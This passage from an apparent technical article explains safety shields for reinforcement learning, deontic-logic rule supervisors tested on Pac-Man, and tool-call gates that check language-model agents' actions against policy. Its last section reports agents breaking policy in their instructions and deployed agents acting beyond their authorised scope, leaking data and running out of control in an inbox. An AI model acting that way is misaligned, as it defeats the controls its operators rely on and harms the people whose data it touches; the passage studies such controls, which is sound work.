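With the shield on, the four policies performed almost equally well, and none lost a game through a collision. With it off, the policy that had trained without a shield won by far the most games. The policy with the most wins under the shield came third without it.

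The player that trained with a shield but without penalties did worst. Like Huang and Ontañón's masked agents, it could not learn from blocked choices. The penalties helped, but not enough to match the unshielded player. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty applies to a move that might lead to a collision several steps later, rather than to the move that causes the collision. This may make it harder for the learner to work out what to avoid.

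*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes switching the shield off gradually during training. The shield is active at each step with a probability that falls over time, so the agent increasingly experiences the results of its own unsafe choices. This method is meant for shields that are stricter than necessary, where a violation during training is unfortunate but not dangerous, so it could not be used to train a robot beside a real drop.

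## What remains of the guarantee when outcomes are uncertain?

A strict shield helps only if some choice of actions rules out every violation. Suppose the can-collecting robot has to cross ice to reach any cans, and it slides into a drop on one crossing in a thousand. The only way to rule out a fall is to stay at the base. An owner who wants the cans has to replace "never fall" with a limit p on the probability of a fall:

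Pr(the run reaches a bad state) ≤ p.

Such a limit is usually meaningful only for finite runs. This robot has about a 63% chance of falling at least once in 1,000 crossings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) points out that the probability of a violation over an infinite run is often 1, as it was for the robot's battery.

A probability limit also makes logs weaker evidence. A single fall proves that the shield, its model or its sensors failed if the rule is "never fall", but not if the rule allows a 10% chance of falling per run. If the true rate were exactly 10%, a set of 20 runs would still have about a one in three chance of including at least three falls. Checking the limit therefore takes either many runs or a calculation from a model of the environment.

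### Small risks that add up

The shield in that 2018 paper compares each action with the safest one available. Let r(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state s, and r(s, a) the lowest it can achieve after taking action a first. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows a if

δ · r(s, a) ≤ r(s).

With δ = 1, the test allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action whose risk is at most twice the lowest achievable risk. At least one action is always allowed, because the safest one always passes.

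This δ-shield does not enforce a limit on the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows why with an example that fits the robot. Suppose the robot has to get past three patches of ice. At each of the first two, it can take a short cut with a 10% risk of a fall or a detour with no risk. The third patch has no detour and also carries a 10% risk. The owner's limit is 20%.

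| Choices at the first two patches | Probability of a fall |
| --- | --- |
| Two detours | 10% |
| One short cut and one detour | 19% |
| Two short cuts | 27.1% |

At either patch, taking the short cut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. That is less than double, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both short cuts, and a robot that takes both exceeds the limit. A shield that blocked both would also prevent the robot from taking just one, which is within the limit. The right decision at the second patch depends on what the robot did at the first, but the δ-shield uses only the current state.

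### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Keeping a record of past risks solves the problem with the patches, but Heck and colleagues prove that no record is enough in general to make a shield both safe and maximally permissive. A safe shield keeps every policy within the limit, and a maximally permissive one never interferes with a policy that would have stayed within the limit without it. The strict shields of the previous section have both properties when the limit is zero.

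In the counterexample, the agent enters one of two rooms at random, with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a risky one that always ends in a violation. The limit is 0.5.

| Action in room 1 | Action in room 2 | Probability of a violation | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

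Suppose the agent arrives in room 1 and proposes the risky action. The shield receives the history and the proposed action, but no information about what the policy would have done in room 2. If it blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that stays within the limit by taking a risk only in room 1. If it allows the action, it must block the risky action in room 2, or a policy that takes both risks would cause a violation every time. But then it interferes with a policy that takes a risk only in room 2, which is also within the limit. Either way, the shield lacks one of the two properties.

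Heck and colleagues extend the example to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem shows that for each such limit some environment has this problem, not that every environment does. At a limit of zero, the problem disappears because any risk in either room exceeds the limit, so the shield can block it without considering the other room.

The limit applies to all the runs a policy could produce, and the shield, like Schneider's monitors, gets only one of them.

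### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore has to rely on some assumption about the choices it cannot observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, whose calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. For each choice, it adds

(probability of the path so far) × (r(s, a) − r(s)),

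and it allows a risky action only if the total stays at or below p − r(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

For the three patches of ice, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first short cut uses 0.09 of it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, bringing the total to 0.171, so the shield requires the detour. But in the two rooms, the allowance is 0.5, and a risky action uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in whichever room the agent enters. The shield allows it in both, and the policy that takes both risks causes a violation every time. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it cannot guarantee that the agent stays within the limit.

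The pessimistic shield instead assumes the most dangerous behaviour in every branch that the agent did not enter. It allows risky actions only after the agent has made enough safe choices to compensate. In the two rooms, it blocks both risky actions. It always keeps the agent within the limit, but it also blocks many policies that would have stayed within the limit without the shield.

A shield is saturated if it is safe and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. There are many such shields for the two rooms. One allows the risky action only in room 1, and another only in room 2. A third allows it with probability up to 0.3 in room 1 and up to 0.7 in room 2, which gives a total risk of at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. The limit does not determine which of these to use. If all the cans are in room 2, the first shield would be a poor choice, although it is as safe as the others.

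Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that produces one, so they approximate it from logs. Their software starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, takes the choices recorded in a log one at a time, and adds each to the allowed set if the shield remains safe. The result depends on the order of the log. If the log begins with a risky action in room 1, the finished shield will never allow the risky action in room 2.

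The software can also build the shield while the agent operates, but it must wait until a run ends to change the rules. Otherwise, an agent in room 1 could propose the risky action, and the software could immediately extend the shield to allow it. In another run, the same could happen in room 2. Each version of the shield would be safe, but the agent would take both risks.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks with exactly known probabilities. In the corridor task, an agent had to avoid a pit on a slippery grid. In the power task, it had to serve requests before a battery ran out. In the other two, it delivered goods by drone. The table gives some of the results for agents trained only for reward. In each of the last three columns, the first figure is the probability of a violation and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The δ-shield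 in the table is a variant that limits the increase in risk itself, because the original allows no risk where the lowest achievable risk is zero.

| Task and limit | No shield | Strict shield | δ-shield | Shield built during operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
| Drone, small map, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
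| Drone, large map, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

In the power and small drone tasks, the δ-shield blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. On the large map, the δ-shield led to less risk and blocked fewer choices than the new shield, but nothing guaranteed that result. The pessimistic shield was overly conservative, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the δ-shield.

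Memory made a large difference in some tasks. On the small drone map, a shield built from logs allowed 66% of choices when it took the history into account and 24% when it did not. On the drone maps, the new shields gained little with agents that acted at random, probably because such agents rarely repeat a history the shield already covers.

Another way around the theorem is to give the shield more information. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent chooses a safety level for each possible next state along with its action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls these levels violation budgets. The average of the next states' budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must also be at least as high as the risk the agent cannot avoid from that state.

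In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it between the rooms before entering one. A policy that takes a risk only in room 1 assigns 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, for an average of 0.5. Each of the three safe policies in the table has a valid division, and the policy that takes both risks has none. Dividing the budget in advance makes it possible to prove that the shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one, without contradicting Heck and colleagues. But the policy now has to output budgets as well as actions, so the shield no longer works with an arbitrary existing policy.

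### When the probabilities come from data

So far, the shield has used the correct probabilities, but in practice someone usually has to estimate them from samples. Suppose the robot crosses a patch of floor 100 times without slipping. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, and a shield built on it would allow any number of crossings. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for a proportion, gives a 95% interval for the risk from 0 to about 3.6%.

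*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses such an interval for every unknown probability and computes the shield for the worst values inside them. All the intervals have to be right at once, so each must be wider. With 1,000 unknown probabilities and an overall confidence of 95%, the interval for the patch would extend to about 10%. A shield with a 5% limit would block the crossing, even though the robot has never slipped there. More samples narrow the intervals and make the shield less restrictive.

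A guarantee such as "with 95% confidence, the robot falls on at most 10% of its trips" then consists of claims of different kinds:

| Claim | Its basis | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy that the shield admits stays within 10% | a theorem | a mistake in the proof or the software |
| The true probabilities lie in the intervals | statistics, with 95% confidence | an unrepresentative sample |
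| The samples come from the environment in which the robot will work, and its states record everything that affects the risk | an assumption about the world | a worn tyre, or a new kind of floor |

The method produces correct intervals for at least 95% of the data sets it could have received, so the 95% refers to data sets, not trips. If the intervals are wrong, the 10% limit may fail on every trip, and taking more trips with the same shield does not reduce that risk.

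The robust method needs one more assumption, because a finite sample alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible. We must already know either which states can follow which, or a minimum probability for every possible transition. Suppose that minimum is 1%. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the outcomes seen so far add up to more than 99%, any other outcome would have a probability below 1%, so no other outcome is possible.

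The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman. The software could sample any state and action in a simulator, up to 20,000 times each, so collecting the data put nothing at risk. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. Shields built from simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed that level when the number of samples was small or moderate. In one version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the required level.

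Each measured safety level came from 15 test runs, averaged over three repetitions, so these tests could not detect small violations of the limit. The theorem is stronger evidence than the tests if its assumptions are true. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses similar intervals for an agent that must learn from a fixed data set.

A model can also be wrong about how other agents behave. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, assume that every other agent chooses its routes with known probabilities, which may come from expert knowledge or past observation. They leave open how to model others that cooperate or work against the learned agent. If a delivery vehicle that normally turns left half the time starts following the learned agent, the calculated collision risk no longer applies.

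### Learning the model during training

A physical robot may have no simulator that can start from any chosen state. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues therefore estimate the transition probabilities while the agent trains. Their method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely each one is. It updates the estimates and computes a new shield after every 1,000 training runs.

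By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can still keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action passes this test, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. The agent therefore always has at least one allowed action, but the 5% limit does not apply to these fallback actions. The shield also does not count risks the agent has already taken, so risks can add up, as they did for the robot on the ice.

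At the start, when the intervals are wide, the shield also cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one that nobody has tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data needed to show that the untried one is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. When they restricted these random choices to the allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. These unshielded steps improve learning, but because of them the shield does not guarantee safety during training.

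They repeated each experiment 100 times and calculated the safety of the final policies from the true probabilities. In a task about avoiding aircraft collisions, 8.3% of runs were unsafe, above the 5% limit. In the other four environments, the figure was between 0% and 4.5%. The shield used its fallback rule most of the time in the aircraft task, where the other aircraft's random movements took more data to learn. Caution also backfired there, because the agent settled on an imperfect route early and its repeated visits narrowed the intervals along that route. Other routes then looked riskier simply because the agent had tried them less often.

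The default method of estimating intervals has no guarantee for finite samples, so the 8.3% does not refute a theorem. One tested alternative does guarantee its intervals for finite samples, but it needs more data and sometimes did not become precise enough to be useful.

The results also depended on how far ahead the shield calculated the risk. In one environment, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. The more rewarding road carried a risk of slipping at every step. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took that road, and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and no runs were unsafe. In another environment, where the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

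*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model of the environment. Its shield limits the expected total cost of a run. If a violation costs 1 and ends the run, and later costs are not discounted, this is the same as limiting the probability of a violation. A neural network learns to predict the lowest cost still achievable after each action. When the agent's choice would exceed its remaining cost budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest predicted cost.

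They prove an upper bound on the expected cost that applies even during training, but the bound depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions, which may be unknown in a new environment. The experiments showed far fewer cost violations even early in training. This is encouraging evidence about those tasks, but it doesn't establish how accurate the predictions would be in others. Their proof that the shield still permits the best safe policy covers only deterministic environments.

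### When the state has to be inferred

All these shields look up the agent's current state, which the agent may not know. Suppose the robot in the previous section's five-cell corridor is in cell 1 or cell 2, but its sensors cannot distinguish the two. Moving right is safe from cell 1 but leads onto the ice from cell 2, so a shield that has to rule out a violation must send the robot left.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* generalises this reasoning. The shield keeps a set of all states that fit the agent's actions and observations so far, and updates it after each step. In the example, the set {1, 2} becomes {0, 1} after a move to the left. The update requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe from every state in whichever set results. GDL-II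 players reason in the same way about which moves are legal.

The number of such sets grows quickly with the number of states, and an environment with 20 states has over a million of them. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the calculation manageable with smaller shields that limit how many states a set may contain.

A set does not record which of its states are likely. Even if the robot has a 99% chance of being in cell 1, the shield sends it left because of the remaining 1%. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) instead starts with a shield for known states and calculates the probability that that shield would allow each action. Here, the probability for moving right is 99%. A designer could accept that, but the guarantee would then also depend on how accurately the model describes the sensors'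 errors.

Logical rules can take uncertain facts into account. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) combines written safety rules with probabilities, estimated from noisy sensors, that the facts in those rules are true. Suppose the rule is that moving right is unsafe if there is ice on the right, and a camera gives a 90% probability of ice. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the policy moves right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, and moving left is certain to be safe, the products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. After rescaling, the robot moves right with probability of about 0.29. The rule remains explicit and readable, but the shield makes a probable violation less likely without enforcing a fixed limit.

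For a camera, even the probability of each kind of error may be unknown. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does not need a precise model of perception. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a single guess into a set of candidates. The method uses examples with known answers to work out how large the set must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The resulting guarantee is local. After an action the shield allows, there is very likely still a way to keep the risk within the limit for a fixed number of steps.

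In a case study, this shield made unsafe states less likely than a shield that assumed perfect perception did. But the agent can reach states where the shield allows no action, so the designer has to decide what the agent should do there. Conformal prediction also assumes that new observations resemble the examples used to set the size of the candidate sets. If those examples were all collected in daylight, the stated probability may not apply at night.

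## What if the rules conflict or have exceptions?

A shield can run out of allowed actions when its sensors or its model leave too much uncertain. Rules written for people can also leave no allowed action, even when every fact is known. Suppose the can-collecting robot has stopped in front of a fire exit to answer a visitor's question. One office rule forbids it to block the exit, and another forbids it to move away from someone who is speaking to it, so both staying and moving break a rule. A competition game in GDL must give every player a legal move in every unfinished position, but few offices check that their rules always leave an allowed action.

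Laws and workplace rules often also have to specify what happens when someone breaks them. A GDL description can leave this out because the game server blocks illegal moves.

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. It writes O(p) for "p is obligatory" and defines the other two from it:

- p is forbidden, F(p), if O(¬p).
- p is permitted, P(p), if O(¬p) does not hold.

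O(p) can be true while p is false. That combination is a violation, and the logic can go on reasoning after it.

### Permitted by silence or by a rule

Under this definition, an action is permitted if no rule forbids it, which logicians call weak permission. A strong permission comes from a rule that explicitly allows the action.

Suppose the robot's rules forbid the server room and allow the kitchen, and the company then opens a roof terrace that the rules don't cover. The robot may drive onto the terrace if weak permission is enough, but not if it needs strong permission. GDL requires strong permission, since a move is illegal unless some rule makes it legal. Either convention gives an answer in every case, but under weak permission a forgotten prohibition lets the robot onto the roof, whereas under strong permission a forgotten permission keeps it out of a harmless room.

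The difference also matters when somebody adds a rule. If the company forbids the robot from entering rooms where people are eating, the robot loses its weak permissions to enter those rooms, but its strong permission to enter the kitchen can remain as an exception.

### Exceptions and duties after a violation

A defeasible rule applies unless something overrides it. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, use a defeasible deontic logic in which an exception takes three lines:

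```
r1:            => robot must not enter the server room
r2: water leak => robot must enter the server room
r2 > r1
```

The reasoner derives an obligation only if an applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule for the opposite is overridden by a stronger one. During a leak, r2 overrides r1, so the robot must go in. The logic does not automatically give priority to the more specific rule, r2, so the rule author has to state that priority in the third line. Without that line, each rule blocks the other and neither conclusion follows. Entering is then weakly permitted, although one rule forbids it and another requires it.

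To allow entry during a leak without requiring it, the company can write r2 as a defeater. A defeater stops a prohibition from taking effect but creates no duty, which is how the logic expresses strong permission. The logic also has strict rules, which have no exceptions.

Some duties arise only once another rule has been broken. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations:

```
The robot must not break cups.
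If the robot breaks a cup, it must report this.
The robot has broken a cup.
```

The robot should now report the broken cup. A single temporal logic formula handles this badly. If the formula requires that the robot never break a cup and that it report every breakage, the first broken cup makes the formula false, whether the robot then reports the cup or hides it.

A duty can also govern how another duty is violated. In Forrester's paradox, from 1984, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do so gently. Since murdering someone gently is still murdering him, simpler deontic logics imply that Smith ought to murder Jones.

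### When every action breaks a rule

At the fire exit, an action mask would rule out both staying and leaving, so it would return an empty list. The robot still has to do something, even if it only stands still, so the software needs a way to compare violations.

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to count the rules each action would break and choose the action that breaks the fewest. Suppose the robot can't stop in time and has to swerve. Swerving left would break two rules, by scratching a desk and dropping a parcel, while swerving right would break one, by hitting a person, so counting favours hitting the person. The count also depends on how the author divides the rules. If "do not hit people" became separate rules for staff and visitors, hitting one of each would count twice, although the harm would be the same.

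Other methods penalize some violations more than others, which means somebody has to choose the penalties. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) encodes rules as constraints that a solver may break for a penalty. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) ranks whole plans by the severity of their penalties and the time they take, and sets different priorities in an emergency.

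### A Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested their logic on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, earning 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and losing 1 point per step. Two ghosts wander at random and can eat him. Eating a power pellet scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers trained an agent by reward and then forbade it to eat ghosts.

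A program called the normative supervisor enforces the ban. At each step it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves. A theorem prover works out which moves the rules forbid, and the policy chooses among the rest. The policy does not change, so the researchers can swap one set of rules for another without retraining it.

To enforce "Do not eat ghosts", the encoding also needs rules for when moving in a given direction counts as eating a ghost. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, at row 5. If Pac-Man moves north, the ghost may move into the same cell. The supervisor derives that the ghost is in range to the north, that moving north therefore counts as eating it, and that moving north is forbidden. It can log these conclusions to explain each blocked move.

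The table gives results from 1,000 games per row, all with a policy that had learned to eat scared ghosts:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game | Forbidden ghosts per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 | – |
| Eat no ghosts ("vegan") | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost ("vegetarian") | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Vegan until the first violation, then anything | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.097 | 0.055 |
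| Vegan until the first violation, then only that colour | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| Vegan, and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The ban cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. A first test in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) had found no violations for this rule and kind of policy, but it covered only 100 games.

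The remaining violations happened when Pac-Man had no permitted move. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this occurs only when Pac-Man is in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. Standing still doesn't help, because a ghost may walk into Pac-Man and get eaten.

In these positions, the supervisor scores each move. It temporarily assumes that the move is obligatory, then subtracts the number of rules this assumption defeats from the number that apply. The policy chooses among the highest-scoring moves. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicts between commands in the Vedas. The score is essentially a count, so it has the same weakness as the swerving robot's, although this hardly matters in Pac-Man because there are so few rules.

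Whenever no move is permitted, the supervisor also saves a report of all the positions and available moves. The researchers could tell from these reports that the violations were forced. But a report covers only the last step. The supervisor does not plan ahead, so it lets Pac-Man walk into a trap, just as a one-step checker lets the robot drive onto the ice.

One accident, which the rule writers had not foreseen, did not count as a violation. If Pac-Man and the blue ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same time, the pellet scares the ghost and Pac-Man eats the ghost. The ghost is not yet scared when Pac-Man chooses the move, so no rule forbids the move and it is weakly permitted.

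An extra rule, meant to prevent such cases, forbade dangerous places. In runs of 100 games, the vegetarian Pac-Man ate one blue ghost without this rule and none with it. In the longer runs, with a better-trained policy, it ate none either way, so the experiment does not show that the rule helped.

Forbidding power pellets kept the vegan Pac-Man from eating ghosts, since the ghosts never became scared, but it lost most games because the policy had not learned to play under this rule. When the supervisor blocked the policy's preferred direction, its second choice was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could stay still until a ghost ate it. The last rule set in the table made winning impossible because some food lay in the forbidden areas.

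The two rule sets that permit eating more ghosts after a violation use defeaters. Neufeld and colleagues describe the violation rates under these rule sets as significantly higher than under the plain ban, and suggest that the extra rewards led the policy into more traps. However, the rule sets produced 55 and 57 violations in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the ban, and chance could explain a difference that small.

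They also added a contrary-to-duty obligation with the same form as Forrester's example: if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still. They applied it to one recorded trap, where moving east, moving west and stopping all broke the ban. Moving in either direction now broke two rules and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. This shows that the logic can handle such a duty, but they report no larger test.

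### Training with a penalty for each violation

In later work, the same group brought the rules into training. Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor's verdicts to punish the agent as it learns. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) write a temporal formula for each way of breaking a rule, and the agent loses points whenever a formula comes true. Each rule has its own formula, so a duty to report broken cups still counts after the first cup breaks. The method penalises violations rather than rewarding compliance because an agent also complies with a rule when the rule does not apply, so it could earn points by prolonging the run.

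*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) treats every rule as a separate objective. It proves that if every state has an action that is best for all the rules at once, some policy minimises the violations of every rule, with later violations counting for less. If obeying one rule means breaking another, whoever writes the rules has to rank them. The penalties have to be the right size to enforce that ranking, and an algorithm calculates them. The calculation took up to 256 gigabytes of memory for just two rules in a small environment.

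*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) searches for suitable penalties by trial and error, which allows it to use neural networks. Its Pac-Man plays in a smaller maze without a supervisor. Under the vegan rule, it ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game, compared with about 3.7 for players trained without the rule. This result is evidence that the policy itself mostly obeys the rule, and the supervised games could not provide such evidence. But it does not guarantee that the policy will always obey, and a new rule requires more training. The supervisor's figure of 0.043 comes from a different maze and learner, so the figures do not show which method is better.

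They also gave Pac-Man rules that conflict. It must not eat ghosts, but it must eat one before its score reaches 100, and the duty ranks above the ban. The best outcome is therefore exactly one ghost per game. Some players had a further duty to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. The table compares two standard training methods, PPO and DQN, each averaged over 20 policies and 10,000 games per policy:

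| Rules | Method | Games that broke the duty to eat | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban and duty | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| Ban and duty | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |
| Ban, duty and stop | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |
| Ban, duty and stop | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% |

PPO came close to the intended compromise, and both methods almost always obeyed the duty to stop. In at least half of the games in the second row, Pac-Man ate no ghost but still did not break the duty to eat one. This can happen only if its score never reached 100, so the rule has a loophole. A monitor that stops the parcel robot before its deadline uses the same kind of loophole.

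*OFTEN-DEEPRL*, a 2025 method that Bartocci and Tappler helped to develop, plans corrections using a logical model of the game. In a comparison by Neufeld and colleagues, its Pac-Man ate an average of 0.06 forbidden ghosts per game under the vegan rule and 0.03 under the vegetarian rule. The vegetarian result was about the same as that of Neufeld and colleagues' own players. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the reward as the agent's mission and uses deontic rules to limit how the agent pursues it. Its logic can express obligations about probabilities.

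### Who ranks the rules?

The case for these logics is that people can review how they resolve value conflicts. A line such as `r2 > r1` means that rule `r2` overrides `r1`. Anyone who disagrees can point to that line, and if the agent has a supervisor, someone can change it without retraining the agent. In a policy trained on a single reward, the same priority would be hidden in the network's weights.

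The logic does not help decide which rule should take priority. Someone must make that contested judgement when writing the ranking, and the derivation that follows is routine. A proof that the robot must enter the server room can be correct even if the ranking behind it is wrong. In their 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers have the right to make such choices.

Both points are correct, but a ranking is easier to review than its consequences. The 2026 paper by Neufeld and colleagues gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Few people would object to that priority, but every trip carries some risk of a collision, so a car that follows the ranking strictly never drives.

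The paper therefore weakens the ranking by weighting the rules with powers of a number b. When two rules conflict, the higher one gets weight b² and the lower one gets weight b. Each policy gets a compliance score between 0 and 1 for each rule. Suppose policy A scores 0.95 on the higher rule and 0.80 on the lower, while policy B scores 0.96 and 0.60. Choosing B over A gains 0.01 × b² and loses 0.20 × b, so leaving the game score aside, B is better only if b is above 20. In one of the Pac-Man experiments, raising b likewise slightly improved compliance with the higher rule but led to many more violations of the lower one.

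Neufeld and colleagues set b to 10, and their search produced a penalty of 1,637 points per ghost for the vegan rule. Nobody can judge from that number alone whether the penalty is too high. A reviewer would have to see how the resulting policies behave, including how many points and games the agent gives up for each violation it avoids.

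## Do rule checks work for language-model agents that use tools?

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "return order 1042" or "delete file 7", that other software carries out. Companies usually try to make such an agent follow their policy by putting the policy in the model's instructions. A tool-call gate is a separate program that checks each call against explicit rules and passes it to the tools only if the rules allow it.

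Agents can often break rules that are in their instructions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent to change bookings or orders. The agent had the policy in its instructions, yet 66.3% of its changes to the airline's database broke at least one of the 16 policy clauses checked. In the retail shop, 30.8% of its changes broke at least one of the 11 clauses checked. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of deployed agents acting outside their authorised scope, including assistants that leaked corporate data and an agent that ran out of control in a researcher's inbox.

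### From a written refund rule to a blocked call

In the benchmark's shop, a customer gets a refund by returning an order, and the policy contains the sentence "An order can only be returned if its status is 'delivered'". NOMOS is a compiler that uses a language model to turn such sentences into rules for a gate. The result for this sentence, slightly rearranged, is

```
type:      FORBIDDEN
tools:     return_delivered_order_items,
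           exchange_delivered_order_items
predicate: order_not_delivered
```

A second sentence requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change. It becomes a PRECONDITION rule, which blocks a call until its predicate, here `user_confirmed`, is true. A FORBIDDEN rule instead blocks a call while its predicate is true. The gate evaluates both types of rule on a store of facts that it fills only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the store does not change if the model writes that the customer has agreed.

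Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp that has not arrived yet. The model looks up the order, and the gate records the status "pending" from the tool's result. When the model proposes the return, the gate blocks the call because `order_not_delivered` is true. The error names the rule and includes the policy sentence, so the model can explain to the customer why the return was blocked. Once the lamp has arrived and the model has looked up the new status, the prohibition no longer applies, but the gate still blocks the return until the customer says yes. The approved call uses up that "yes", so the next change needs a new one.

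Now suppose the model proposes the return without looking up the order at all. The store then contains no status, and the result depends on how somebody phrased the rule:

| Status in the store | Prohibition: block if the order is not delivered | Precondition: block until the order is delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| delivered | allow | allow |
| pending | block | block |
| none | allow | block |

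The prohibition blocks a call only if a fact against it is recorded, so when nothing is recorded the call is weakly permitted, in the terms of the previous section. The precondition requires strong permission, so it blocks the call until a fact allowing it is recorded. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. Of the 40 violations that still got past their gate in the shop, five broke a requirement to look up the order first, which the compiled rules lacked.

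### What the rules can refer to

Progent and AgentSpec, two earlier systems, mainly check the pending tool call. A Progent rule can refer to the tool's name and arguments, so it can limit the size of a refund but can't check what should have happened several steps earlier.

Li and colleagues built VIGIL for such rules. Their main example is an agent that processes video from a car's camera. One tool estimates how the camera moved, and another uses the estimate to mark moving objects such as pedestrians. The rule is that any intermediate result that needs validation must be validated before another tool uses it. In a recorded run, the agent validated the final output but never the motion estimate. Each call looked correct by itself, and the final file passed its format check even though it depended on the unvalidated estimate.

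VIGIL keeps an ordered log of tool calls and tracks which output became which input. The rule requires that whenever a tool uses an object that needs validation, an earlier step has validated that same object, so validating the final file does not count for the motion estimate. A solver checks the rule against the log plus the pending call and, if they conflict, identifies the call responsible. Obligations that a later step could still fulfil are checked at the end of the run.

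When several agents work at once, an ordered log can be misleading, because an event may come before an action without having influenced it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor called FORGE that instead keeps a graph, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic-programming language closely related to GDL, with the same restriction on negation. In these rules `:-` means "if":

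```
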